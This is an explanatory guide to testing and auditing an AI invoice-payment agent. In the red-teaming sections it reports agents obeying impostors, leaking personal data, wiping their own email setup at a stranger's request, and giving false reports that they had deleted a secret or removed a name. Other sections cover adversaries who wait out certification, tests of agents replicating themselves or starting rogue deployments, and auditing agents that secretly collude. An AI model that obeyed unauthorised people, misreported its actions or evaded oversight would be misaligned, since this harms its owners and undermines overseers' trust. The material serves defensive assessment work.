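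Kaur doesn't conclude that such tests are worthless. Seven of the eight sets are large enough to meet the 299-run standard for a failure rate of 1%. A clean record of 520 runs is about 14 times as likely at a true failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only about 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps to decide between those two rates.

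Testing alone becomes impractical for the worst failures, because the lower the tolerable failure rate, the more runs are needed. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. For a requirement such as "never pay an account that is not on the supplier list", the buyer would do better to have ordinary code block payments to unlisted accounts, then test that code.

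### When the bound does not apply

The formula assumes that each run is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose 300 clean runs consist of ten invoices from each of 30 suppliers. If the agent can read one supplier's layout, it can probably read the other nine invoices from that supplier as well. Kaur adjusts for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 300 runs are worth about 158 and the bound rises from 1% to 1.9%. If the ten results in each group were always identical, 300 runs would be worth only 30, and the bound would be 9.5%. (The values of ρ are invented. Kaur treats the adjustment as a rough guide and recommends a model of the dependence for the final report.)

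Altered copies of one invoice, such as those in metamorphic tests, raise the same problem, as do runs that share the agent's memory. Kaur counts 100 attempts to trick the agent as one trial if the tester learns from each reply, because the attempts then depend on one another.

The tests must also resemble real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful prompts, HarmBench, with 9,089 real conversations. The test prompts had a textual similarity score of about 0.18 with one another but only about 0.06 with the real conversations. Neither figure measures how close the test prompts are to real attacks, because most of the real users were not attempting any.

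Suppose 10% of the buyer's invoices are crumpled scans, but the invoice agent was tested only on 299 tidy PDFs. The test results bound its failure rate on PDFs at 1%, but the agent could still fail on every scan. Its overall failure rate could then be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or 10.9%.

A record also covers only the version tested. If the vendor changes the model after 150 clean runs and the assessor completes another 149, the new version has a record of 149, which gives a bound of 2%. The assessor could add the two records only by assuming that the change made no difference.

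Finally, the oracle has to detect the failures. Suppose the model that grades the runs catches only 70% of faulty ones. If it flags none in 299 runs, the 1% bound applies to failures it would catch. The bound on all failures is 1% / 0.7, or about 1.4%.

### Tasks with many steps

Small failure rates add up when a task has many steps. An agent with a 1% chance of failing at each of 20 steps will fail 18% of tasks (1 − 0.99²⁰). An assessor who tests the reading, matching, paying and recording of invoices separately, with 299 clean runs for each, can't claim a 1% bound on the failure rate of the whole process. The four bounds add up to about 4%, and the chance that all four hold may be below 95%. Running each test invoice through all four steps is simpler.

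Testing the steps separately makes more sense when evaluators want to know whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up a copy of itself on another computer. Agents succeed so rarely that evaluators learn little from attempts at the whole task. Instead, they divide it into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state at each one and record whether it reaches the next. In these tests, a clean record means the agent never succeeded.

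Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that such a record can support very different claims, depending on what the agent loses when it fails. They reanalysed a 2024 test in which two early Gemini models each failed ten times at each of four milestones. They asked how many attempts such an agent could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

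If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, a formula gives 169 attempts and a computer-assisted proof gives 185. The number drops to ten if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed.

This is because an agent that starts again after each failure needs four successes in a row. If each success has probability p, the chance of completing the task within B attempts is roughly B × p⁴. The clean record limits p to about 0.088 when all four milestones are equally hard, and the exact form of the bound, (B − 3) × 0.088⁴, reaches 1% just after 169 attempts. An agent that keeps its progress needs any four successes, even with failures between them, so its chance rises much faster with more attempts.

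Someone trying to defraud the invoice buyer might similarly have to get a false note into the agent's memory, then have a new account accepted, then have an invoice approved. If the note stays in memory after a failed attempt, the attacker keeps that progress. An assessor who restores the memory between runs would then need to state that the buyer won't do so in real use.

The calculations assume that the agent can complete the task only by passing every milestone in order, and that every attempt counts towards the total. Most importantly, they assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in real use never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. The test can't check this last assumption, which would be false if the agent learned from its failures or if one hidden factor made all the milestones easy at once. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite evidence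 that milestone tests can underestimate how often agents complete the whole task.

### Adversaries who wait for the test to end

The clean-record bound also assumes that the failure rate stays the same after the test. An adversary can raise that rate without changing the vendor's code. For example, a dishonest supplier could send normal invoices during the trial, then try to manipulate the agent once the buyer trusts it.

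Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that under certain conditions no finite test can rule out an adversary that waits until the agent is certified before acting. During testing, the assessor sees exactly what an agent that nobody was attacking would have shown, so any test that certifies good agents will certify this one equally often.

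An adversary can expect to cause at least H × (v − p) × (1 − γ) extra failures. H is the number of tasks that nobody checks after certification, v is the failure rate during the attack, p is the normal failure rate, and 1 − γ is the lowest acceptable chance that the test certifies an unattacked agent. In an invented example, the buyer leaves 1,000 invoices unchecked, an attack raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 30%, and the test certifies unattacked agents 95% of the time. The adversary can then expect to cause at least 1,000 × 0.299 × 0.95, or about 284, extra failures. The number of test runs isn't in the formula, so a longer test doesn't lower this minimum if it still certifies unattacked agents as often.

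The result requires an adversary who can leave the agent's behaviour completely unchanged during the test, can see when the agent is certified, and still has access afterwards. It also requires that nobody checks later results or withdraws the certificate. If any of these conditions fails, the proof doesn't apply, although attacks may still succeed.

Singh also tried the strategy on an agent in a simulated bank. After passing assessment, the agent broke security rules in 96 of 192 tasks with the adversary active and in none of 191 with the adversary inactive. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, an old model, so the rate may not apply to current agents, but the proof doesn't depend on the model.

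In another experiment, a monitor kept counting violations after certification and permanently stopped the agent when there were too many. Average violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 in deployments of up to 24 tasks, even though the adversary knew how the monitor worked. Part of this drop came from the agent doing less work, since it completed about 12 tasks on average instead of 24. Violations per completed task fell from about 0.50 to 0.31. The monitor raised no false alarms in 48 deployments without an active attack. It relied on a trustworthy record of each violation, which the invoice buyer would have to get from the bank.

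### What to report

Readers can't check a bound unless they know what the assessor counted. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. Even exact counts can mislead if the unit is unclear. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic described four failures among 328 prompts, but it had generated five responses to each prompt. The figures therefore don't give the failure rate per response, which is closer to what users experience than the rate per prompt.

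Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, but many are meant for large developers, so an assessor of a single business agent can use fewer. The shorter template below is filled in with invented results for the invoice agent.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Harness files matching the signed list of 2 November, the dated model identifier, and memory restored before each run |
| Requirement | The agent pays the wrong account, supplier or amount on no more than 1% of invoices |
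| Sampling | 320 invoices drawn at random from last year's 14,200, including scans and foreign currencies |
| Unit | One run of one invoice |
| Dependence | No more than two invoices from any supplier; no adjustment made |
| Stopping rule | 320 runs, fixed before the first run |
| Counts | 320 started, 312 finished, 0 wrong payments, 8 stopped at the step limit before paying |
| Oracle | A script compared the fake bank's records with an accountant's answers and caught all 40 planted errors |
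| Bound | At most 0.96% of finished runs, at 95% confidence, by 1 − 0.05^(1/312) |
| Bound if all unfinished runs count as failures | About 4.5% of started runs, at 95% confidence |
| Consistency | 20 other invoices run ten times each; 19 correct every time and one correct in seven of ten runs |
| Not covered | Deliberate attacks, new suppliers, and any later change to the agent or its memory |
| Verdict | Pass for finished runs; fail if all unfinished runs count as failures, because the 95% interval for the success rate (95.1% to 98.7%) is then wholly below the required 99% |

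## Have people try to make the agent fail

Hostile testing, often called red-teaming, has people try to make the agent break its requirements. It covers attacks that past records probably lack. For example, a clerk read last year's invoices, so a random sample of them probably contains none written to trick an AI agent. The testers look for one serious counterexample, such as a single payment to an unlisted account. Because they pick attempts they think might work, their results can't be used to estimate a failure rate. If 6 of 40 attacks succeed (invented figures), the 15% reflects the testers' choices as much as the agent's weaknesses.

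### Write down who might attack

Testers need a threat model, a statement of who might attack the agent, by what route and with what access. Without one, they may spend a week on attacks that no real attacker could carry out, and the vendor can dismiss their findings as unrealistic.

For the invoice agent, a first version could look like this:

| Attacker | Starting access | Route | Result that counts as a breach |
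|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest supplier, or a thief using a real supplier's mailbox | Already on the supplier list | Text in an invoice, attachment or email | The agent changes a bank account or pays twice |
| Employee | Can message the agent and knows the approval rules | Claims to be the manager, or edits a file the agent reads | The agent pays more than €5,000 without approval |
| Outsider | Knows only the address for invoices | Poses as a supplier, or floods the mailbox | The agent pays an unlisted account or misses due dates |
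| Another agent, such as one that places orders | Exchanges messages with the invoice agent | Passes on a false instruction that someone planted in it | The agent acts without checking the buyer's records |

The threat model should also state what each attacker can't do and how many attempts they get. For example, the buyer may assume that no outsider can log in to its bank, but a supplier can send a new invoice every week.

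Most of these attacks need little technical skill. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." It recommends deciding first who can talk to the agent, then where the agent can act, and assuming that somebody can manipulate the model.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means getting an agent to follow instructions from someone who has no authority to give them. The attacker can send the instructions directly or put them in something the agent will read during another job, such as an invoice, a web page or its own stored notes.

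It is hard to prevent because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's text in the same form, as one stream of tokens. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls it a structural feature of these systems rather than a fixable bug. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, is somewhat more optimistic. According to AI Engineer's *State of the Claw*, a summary of one of his talks, he thinks stronger models have become better at handling a single web page or email clearly labelled as untrusted, but he accepts that repeated, unrestricted contact with an agent still gives attackers opportunities.

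Steinberger also describes the risk of combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. The invoice agent has all three.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents, each on its own isolated virtual machine. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, and they could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights.

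Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks using the agents and trying to break them, and found at least ten significant security breaches. They didn't try to estimate how often the agents failed. The study also doesn't show which model was safer, because the researchers didn't test both with the same attacks.

#### The stranger's secret

A researcher who didn't own the agent Ash asked it to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed, but revealed on Discord that a secret existed. She asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After she kept pressing, it proposed resetting its whole email setup and asked her to confirm, which she did. Ash then wiped its local email client, lost access to its mail and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner could still see the email on the provider's website, and he had to reinstall the software.

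Ash asked for confirmation before a drastic step, but it asked the stranger instead of the owner whose email it was about to disable. The invoice agent could make the same mistake by asking the supplier about an invoice that doesn't match, unless its requirement to "ask a person" names the person.

#### The false owner

Another tester repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information, and Ash referred the tester to its owner, Chris. The tester changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash detected that the permanent user ID didn't match Chris's and refused. The tester then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation and accepted the tester as its owner. It followed the tester's orders to delete the files holding its memory and tool settings, and the tester changed its name and reassigned administrative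 access.

Several researchers had already tried and failed to impersonate the owner. A tester who has posed as the invoice buyer's manager by email should therefore try again through every other channel the agent accepts.

#### The bank account number

The agent Jarvis managed a mailbox in which researchers had planted invented personal details. It refused a direct request for a social security number, but when a researcher asked for the full emails, it handed over that number and a bank account number. The researcher then claimed that the account number was wrong and asked Jarvis to correct it in the stored email. He argued that Jarvis's designers must have wanted it to make such corrections, since it shared storage with the mail server. Jarvis refused every time and would handle emails only through the normal interface.

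Someone buying an agent to handle invoices would want it to refuse such a change, since a thief can redirect a payment by altering an account number. But only one researcher tried to persuade the agent, using one line of argument, and the agent had already leaked the number it declined to change.

Some refusals also rested on poor reasoning. A researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and alleging that an impostor controlled the owner's accounts. Both refused at once. Later they sought confirmation through the owner's Discord account and treated the reply as proof that nothing was wrong. An impostor who controlled that account could have sent the same message. Testers should read the traces of failed attacks too, because a small change might make a failed attack succeed.

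### Reports that did not match the facts

Ash's claim to have deleted the secret was one of several false or misleading reports. When a researcher objected that Ash had published his name, Ash told him it had removed the record. It had edited its memory files, but the name was still in the conversation it was working from. Ash also announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, then answered the next person who wrote. Another agent, Mira, promised to refuse certain file requests, but the researchers found no such rule in its memory files.

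In a hostile test, these errors can hide a successful attack or make a failed one look successful. The invoice agent might save a supplier's new bank details but report that it rejected them, or report a change it never made. The assessor should count an attack as successful only if the supplier list, bank records or outgoing mail show that it worked.

### The dispute over the setup

OpenClaw's developers objected that the researchers had tested an arrangement the software doesn't support. OpenClaw's documentation allows one operator, or a team whose members trust one another, to share an installation. It excludes use by people who don't trust each other, because anyone who can message an agent can also make use of its tools. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels by default answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message. (Both pages are undated,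 so some of the wording may be newer than the study.)

OpenClaw Report, an unsigned site that sides with the developers, adds that the study did not compare OpenClaw with any similar system. Steinberger said more generally in his talk that security tests should disclose the settings and access needed to produce a result. According to *OpenClaw's Hypergrowth*, he also complained that the researchers gave the agents administrator rights and did not disclose this.

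That complaint seems to be wrong, although the first version did omit something important. In its setup section, Shapira and colleagues reported the unrestricted commands and administrator rights, but didn't mention there that OpenClaw advised against letting untrusted people message an agent. The later web version includes that advice and calls the arrangement a "homebrewed" system for several agents and users.

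The researchers say they wanted their tests to match what publicly deployed agents will face, and to give an early warning rather than criticise an unfinished product. Wired's *OpenClaw Agents Can Be Guilt-Tripped Into Self-Sabotage* notes that OpenClaw's guidelines describe conversations with several people as insecure, but that no technical restriction prevents them.

The study is weak evidence of how OpenClaw behaves when used as its makers advise. It doesn't show that strangers could take over an assistant that listens only to its owner. But a few of the faults could occur without a stranger. For example, an agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept answering messages it had already answered.

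The study is convincing as a test of the system the researchers built. It shows that agents with these models and permissions can leak data and obey impostors when strangers can reach them. Nobody can conclude from it that OpenClaw is worse than its rivals, because it didn't compare them.

The invoice buyer can't fully follow the single-user advice, because the agent has to read mail from suppliers. The study's setup was similar in this respect, although it involved broader control of a computer than a payment agent needs.

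### Repeat the attacks in a structured suite

Free-form attacks reveal unexpected failures but are hard to repeat. A structured suite runs a fixed set of attacks on a fixed set of tasks, so an assessor can compare versions of an agent. AgentDojo, released in 2024, has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases, some of them in a simulated bank. In each security case, the agent works on a user's task and reads material that contains an attacker's instruction. Code then checks separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

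Testing an agent only with fixed attacks can make it look safer than it is. In January 2025, NIST's AI safety institute, now CAISI, reported on an AgentDojo agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, but a new one that testers developed against that agent succeeded 81% of the time. The model is old, but the same problem probably applies to newer ones.

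According to The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email*, 91% of injection attacks on OpenClaw succeeded in an independent audit in early 2026. Yet one OpenClaw agent in *Agents of Chaos* refused every injection a researcher tried, including encoded text, instructions inside an image and more than 14 variations on false claims of authority. Newer work on such agents includes *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026) and *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which automates the attacks. Since results vary so much between installations, the buyer should use these methods to run its own cases.

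In an invented example, an assessor combines 20 invoices with six kinds of attack: false identity, urgent pressure, hidden text, fake system messages, altered memory and instructions from another agent. Running each combination five times gives 600 runs. The attacker succeeds in nine, all involving altered memory. The success rate is 1.5% overall but 9% for the 100 runs with altered memory. At 9%, an attacker with 20 independent attempts would have about an 85% chance of succeeding at least once.

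The assessor should also count how many invoices the agent still handled correctly during the attacks, since an agent could block all six classes by holding every invoice.

### Rules for the testers

Testers should attack only systems they own or have written permission to test. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a safety study of OpenClaw, is a good model. The researchers used their own installation, kept the payment service in test mode, sent email only to addresses they controlled and backed up the files. *Agents of Chaos* shows why the limit on email matters. A researcher posing as the owner of an agent called Ash invented an emergency about a named person, and Ash sent the accusation to its contacts. Within minutes, people were asking her about it.

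The team should agree in advance when to stop an attack. One researcher sent an agent emails with attachments of about 10 MB and stopped when the mail server failed after the tenth. She had shown that the attack worked, and continuing would only have added to the damage. The invoice testers should also stop if they see another customer's data, the agent reaches a real account, or costs pass a set limit.

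Testers should report flaws privately. OpenClaw asks people to email its security team and publish nothing until it has fixed the problem. It also closes reports that show only a prompt injection, unless the attack gets past a policy, login or sandbox. A vendor with a similar rule may reject a finding that matters a lot to the buyer, which is another reason to agree on the threat model first.

A useful failure report includes the agent's version and settings, the attacker's access, the trace, the end state and the requirement the agent broke. Steinberger said that OpenClaw had received 1,142 security reports, about 17 a day, and that few came with a useful fix. A small vendor could struggle to handle far fewer. If the flaw is in the rented model or the bank's interface, the assessor should also tell the model's provider or the bank.

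After a repair, the testers repeat the original attack from the same saved state. If the attack used to work in one run out of ten, it would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time even if the repair did nothing. It takes 29 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%. The testers should then try variations of the attack. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher planted instructions in a shared document linked from Ash's memory. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher kept rewording the instructions, and Ash eventually complied in every case. The testers also need to rerun ordinary invoices, in case the repaired agent now refuses valid ones.

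No number of failed attacks proves that the agent is secure, so the assessor has to decide beforehand when to stop. A reasonable rule is to continue until at least two people have tried every route in the threat model and the last two days have produced no new kind of failure, with an upper limit on cost. Testers can stop sooner if they find a breach so serious that the vendor must redesign the agent anyway. They should log every attempt, including unsuccessful ones, which Shapira and colleagues did only in part. A buyer who reads that nobody broke the agent needs to know how long the testers tried.

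## Grade the independence of the audit

How much a buyer can rely on an audit also depends on who did it and what tools and evidence they used. Suppose the invoice vendor sends the buyer a favourable report and calls it independent. If another team at the vendor produced the report using the agent's own model and the vendor's logs, that team may have missed the same faults as the agent.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an auditor's independence by asking who controls and pays the auditor, which technical components the auditor and the agent share, and who could have altered the evidence without anyone noticing. Professional codes for auditors instead treat independence as something an auditor either has or lacks.

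### Three grades and the weakest link

Each answer gets a grade from 0 to 3:

| Grade | Control (P) | Shared components (S) | Evidence (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model, instructions, safety filters, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different version of the model, but shared tools, filters or hosting | Logs that the agent can't alter but its provider can |
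| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | Another company's model and different tools, with at most a shared cloud service | Signed logs whose hashes an outside witness holds, so later changes show |
| 3 | An auditor whom a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared model and a separate route to the data, as with ordinary code that anyone can rerun | Records from attested hardware, which the provider can't make up either |

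The overall grade is the lowest of the three, min(P, S, E), because someone who wants an undeserved good report needs only one weakness. They can put pressure on the auditor, rely on a blind spot that the auditor shares, or change the records. An auditor appointed by a regulator who checks the agent with the agent's own model therefore gets an overall grade of 0.

Two further rules make the grades harder to inflate. If either side won't disclose its components, S can't be higher than 1. E is the grade of the weakest record that the conclusions depend on, so one vendor log among those records lowers E to 1 even if all the others are signed.

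The S grade concerns software. An accountant who reworks a payment by hand shares no model with the agent, so that check gets a 3. But people and models may still find the same invoices hard. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that 27 programs written independently to one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

### Two audits of the invoice agent

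In the first audit, the vendor's quality team has a second agent recheck last month's payments. The team reports to the same manager as the developers. The second agent uses the same model and tools as the first, and it reads the vendor's logs. The grades are P = 1, S = 0 and E = 1, so the overall grade is 0, however carefully the team worked.

In the second audit, the vendor hires an outside accounting firm. The firm writes a short program to compare each payment with the buyer's purchase orders and supplier list, and uses another company's model to look for hidden instructions. It takes its records from the buyer's gateway, which signs them, and the buyer's accountant holds the daily hashes. The grades are P = 2, S = 3 and E = 2, for an overall grade of 2.

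If the buyer hired the firm instead, P could arguably rise to 3. The scale doesn't list buyers as examples of third parties, but a buyer who hasn't yet paid has a strong reason to want the faults found. That reason weakens once a manager has to defend the purchase. The overall grade would still be 2 because of the evidence.

None of this measures the quality of the tests. An audit that never tried a duplicate invoice could still get 3 for everything.

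### Errors that the auditor and the agent share

Suppose the agent misses a faulty invoice, such as one with an altered bank account, with probability p, and the auditor's model misses it with probability q. The correlation ρ measures how far their misses coincide, with 0 meaning that they are unrelated. The chance that both miss the fault is:

P(both miss) = pq + ρ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

If p and q are both 0.1, the square root is 0.09. The agent and the auditor then miss the same 0.01 of the faults when ρ = 0, and the same 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09, or about 0.05, when ρ = 0.44. Out of 1,000 faulty invoices, the agent misses 100. An auditor with ρ = 0 would miss 10 of those 100, and one with ρ = 0.44 would miss about 50, even though each auditor misses 100 of the 1,000 overall.

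The figure of 0.44 comes from a study of model judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A panel of n judges is then worth this many independent votes:

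n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

The denominator is the design effect, which also reduced the value of test runs from the same supplier. As the panel grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so even a hundred such judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 votes. (Ghanem and Al-Bander round the panel's worth to two votes, which gives their slightly higher correlation of 0.44.)

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best model was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. If nine models approve a payment, the buyer has much weaker evidence than nine independent opinions would provide.

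But labelling sentences is very different from auditing payments, and some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Ghanem and Al-Bander call the comparison indicative and haven't measured the correlation in real audits.

A larger panel may still help, depending on why the errors coincide. If certain hidden instructions fool every model, adding models won't catch them. If faults vary in difficulty, each extra reviewer has some chance of finding the hard ones. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the study's calculations, pointed out that the correlation between pairs of reviewers can't distinguish these cases. With the same error rate and correlation, the chance that nine reviewers all miss a fault is 4.64% in the first case and could be as low as 0.94% in the second. An assessor would need to test panels of at least three to tell the cases apart.

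### Modelled detection rates

Ghanem and Al-Bander also model audits of a procurement agent much like the invoice agent. They consider faults that the agent has already missed, and calculate the chance that an audit both finds and reports them:

| Fault | Internal audit, same model family, provider's logs (1, 0, 1) | External audit, different models and ordinary code, attested records (2, 3, 3) |
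|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction suppresses a warning | 5.9% | 77.3% |
| A duplicate invoice has altered payee details | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| An operator rewrites the log | 0% | 90.0% |
| The agent and the auditing agent secretly cooperate | 0% | 77.3% |

These rates are calculated from assumed parameters, not measured. For the internal audit, the researchers assume that 90% of the auditing agent's misses have a cause it shares with the audited agent, which leaves the auditing agent a 9.9% chance of catching a fault. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, so the chance that a fault is caught and reported is 5.9% (0.6 × 9.9%). The zeros come from assuming that ordinary logs contain no usable trace of the last two faults. In the external audit, code catches every duplicate, and the firm reports 90% of its findings.

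Other plausible values for the two internal assumptions change the 5.9% to between 2.0% and 15.7%. The 77.3% falls to 45.8% if the external auditor's models share errors with the agent as much as Kohli's judges did with one another. The gap between the two audits remains large in all these cases, but the individual figures are not detection rates for real audits.

The model also leaves out what people find for themselves. An internal accountant who checked the invoices herself would improve on the 5.9%. It doesn't penalize false alarms either, so an auditor who flagged every invoice would get a perfect score.

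### Where the weakest-link rule misleads

Taking the lowest grade makes sense only if a 1 for control is about as bad as a 1 for evidence, and nobody has established that. In the model, an internal team with different models and attested records (1, 3, 3) finds and reports at least 51.6% of every type of fault. An audit graded 2 on everything finds and reports only 45.8% for three of the four types, yet the rule ranks it higher. Audits with the same overall grade can also differ widely, since those graded 1 find and report from 0% to 51.6% of the type of fault they handle worst.

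Averaging the three grades would be worse than taking the lowest. Across all 64 possible combinations, the average overstated an audit's worst-case performance in 92.2% of cases, while the lowest grade overstated it in 26.6%. Multiplying the grades overstated it in only 15.6% but understated it more often than the lowest grade did. The lowest grade is therefore a reasonable summary, but a buyer should ask for all three grades and the reasons for them.

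The three grades can also guide spending. An outside firm that used the agent's own model family on tamper-evident records (2, 0, 2) would find and report only 8.9% of three types of fault, far fewer than the internal team with different models. If these assumptions are roughly right, a buyer on a small budget should secure the records and switch the audit to a different model family before paying for an outside firm.

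The buyer should also check who awarded the grades. One verification company gave its own records a 2 for both control and evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat these grades as a claim because the company was reviewing itself.

### What METR agreed with four AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how outside assessment of large developers works in practice. METR examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them hard to shut down.

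Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after their comments.

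These terms gave METR more editorial freedom than its earlier agreements, some of which had required a company's approval before publication. But a company could withdraw without the public finding out if it had not yet approved information for the report. It could also redact any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so the report leaves out some interesting supporting details without a note.

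METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with the companies and that this affected its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, but it stands by its conclusions. An unpaid assessor can also feel this pressure, because it will need access again next year. METR couldn't get a 3 for control because it had no way to stop a company from withdrawing.

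The invoice buyer can avoid one of these weaknesses with a contract clause that lets the assessor disclose publicly that the vendor has withdrawn.

Brundage and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest level is for time-limited audits of particular systems, and the highest requires continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. These levels combine several factors, including access and duration, while Ghanem and Al-Bander grade independence separately. By analogy, a few weeks of testing one version of the invoice agent would rank near the bottom, even if the assessor were entirely independent.

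### What laws and accords require

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, the two-page accord calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable ones, to set up four layers of control:

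- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it also doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An outside firm could apparently satisfy it while relying on the developer's own model and logs.

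Illinois has gone further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026 and which requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit them every year from 2028. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The audit covers the developer's compliance with the Act and its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

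By contrast, the laws in California and New York and parts of the EU's AI Act generally rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Even in Illinois, the developer hires its own auditor, so the audit scores 2 for control.

The Illinois audit does not apply to the invoice vendor. It covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the vendor meets neither condition.

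CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a California law that requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering. Registered auditors must avoid financial, business and employment ties that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and must sign a statement that they followed the law. Licensed accountants can be exempt from some of these rules.

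A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill defined a covered audit as one that a state statute requires. If the final law kept that definition, an assessor the invoice buyer hires voluntarily won't need to register.

Under a companion law, SB 813, working groups develop standards for organisations that verify AI systems. Virginia has told a state commission to recommend how to license such organisations, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

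Article 43 of the EU's AI Act determines who checks a high-risk system before it goes on sale. For most of the listed uses, such as employment and credit, the provider assesses the system itself. Some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for the task. Ghanem and Al-Bander equate notified-body assessment with a score of 3 for control, which seems generous, because the provider can usually choose the notified body and normally pays it. They also note that Article 43 doesn't address shared components or altered evidence. The invoice agent probably isn't high-risk, so its vendor needs neither kind of assessment.

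The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for companies with the most capable general-purpose models to use qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions. This provision doesn't apply to a vendor that rents its model from another company either.

An audit law can still apply to a small vendor because of what its agent does. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, so a vendor could be affected if its agent screened job applicants. If the agent pays invoices instead, the buyer has to require an audit in the contract.

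### Payment, accreditation, cost and capture

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to please that company. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that worked on the Illinois and California bills, puts some trust in reputation to keep auditors honest. It compares AI auditors to accounting firms and notes that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's books. But fear of losing its reputation didn't stop Andersen from approving them. Having a regulator or insurer pay the auditor would remove this incentive, although auditors that score 3 for control barely exist yet.

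Accreditation could keep out incompetent auditors if there were agreed standards to accredit them against. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 for this reason, as Citizen Portal reports. It called the registry premature and warned that registration without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits. (The Chamber represents businesses, some of which could have to pay for audits.) SB 813 may supply some of the missing standards. They will be hard to keep current, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

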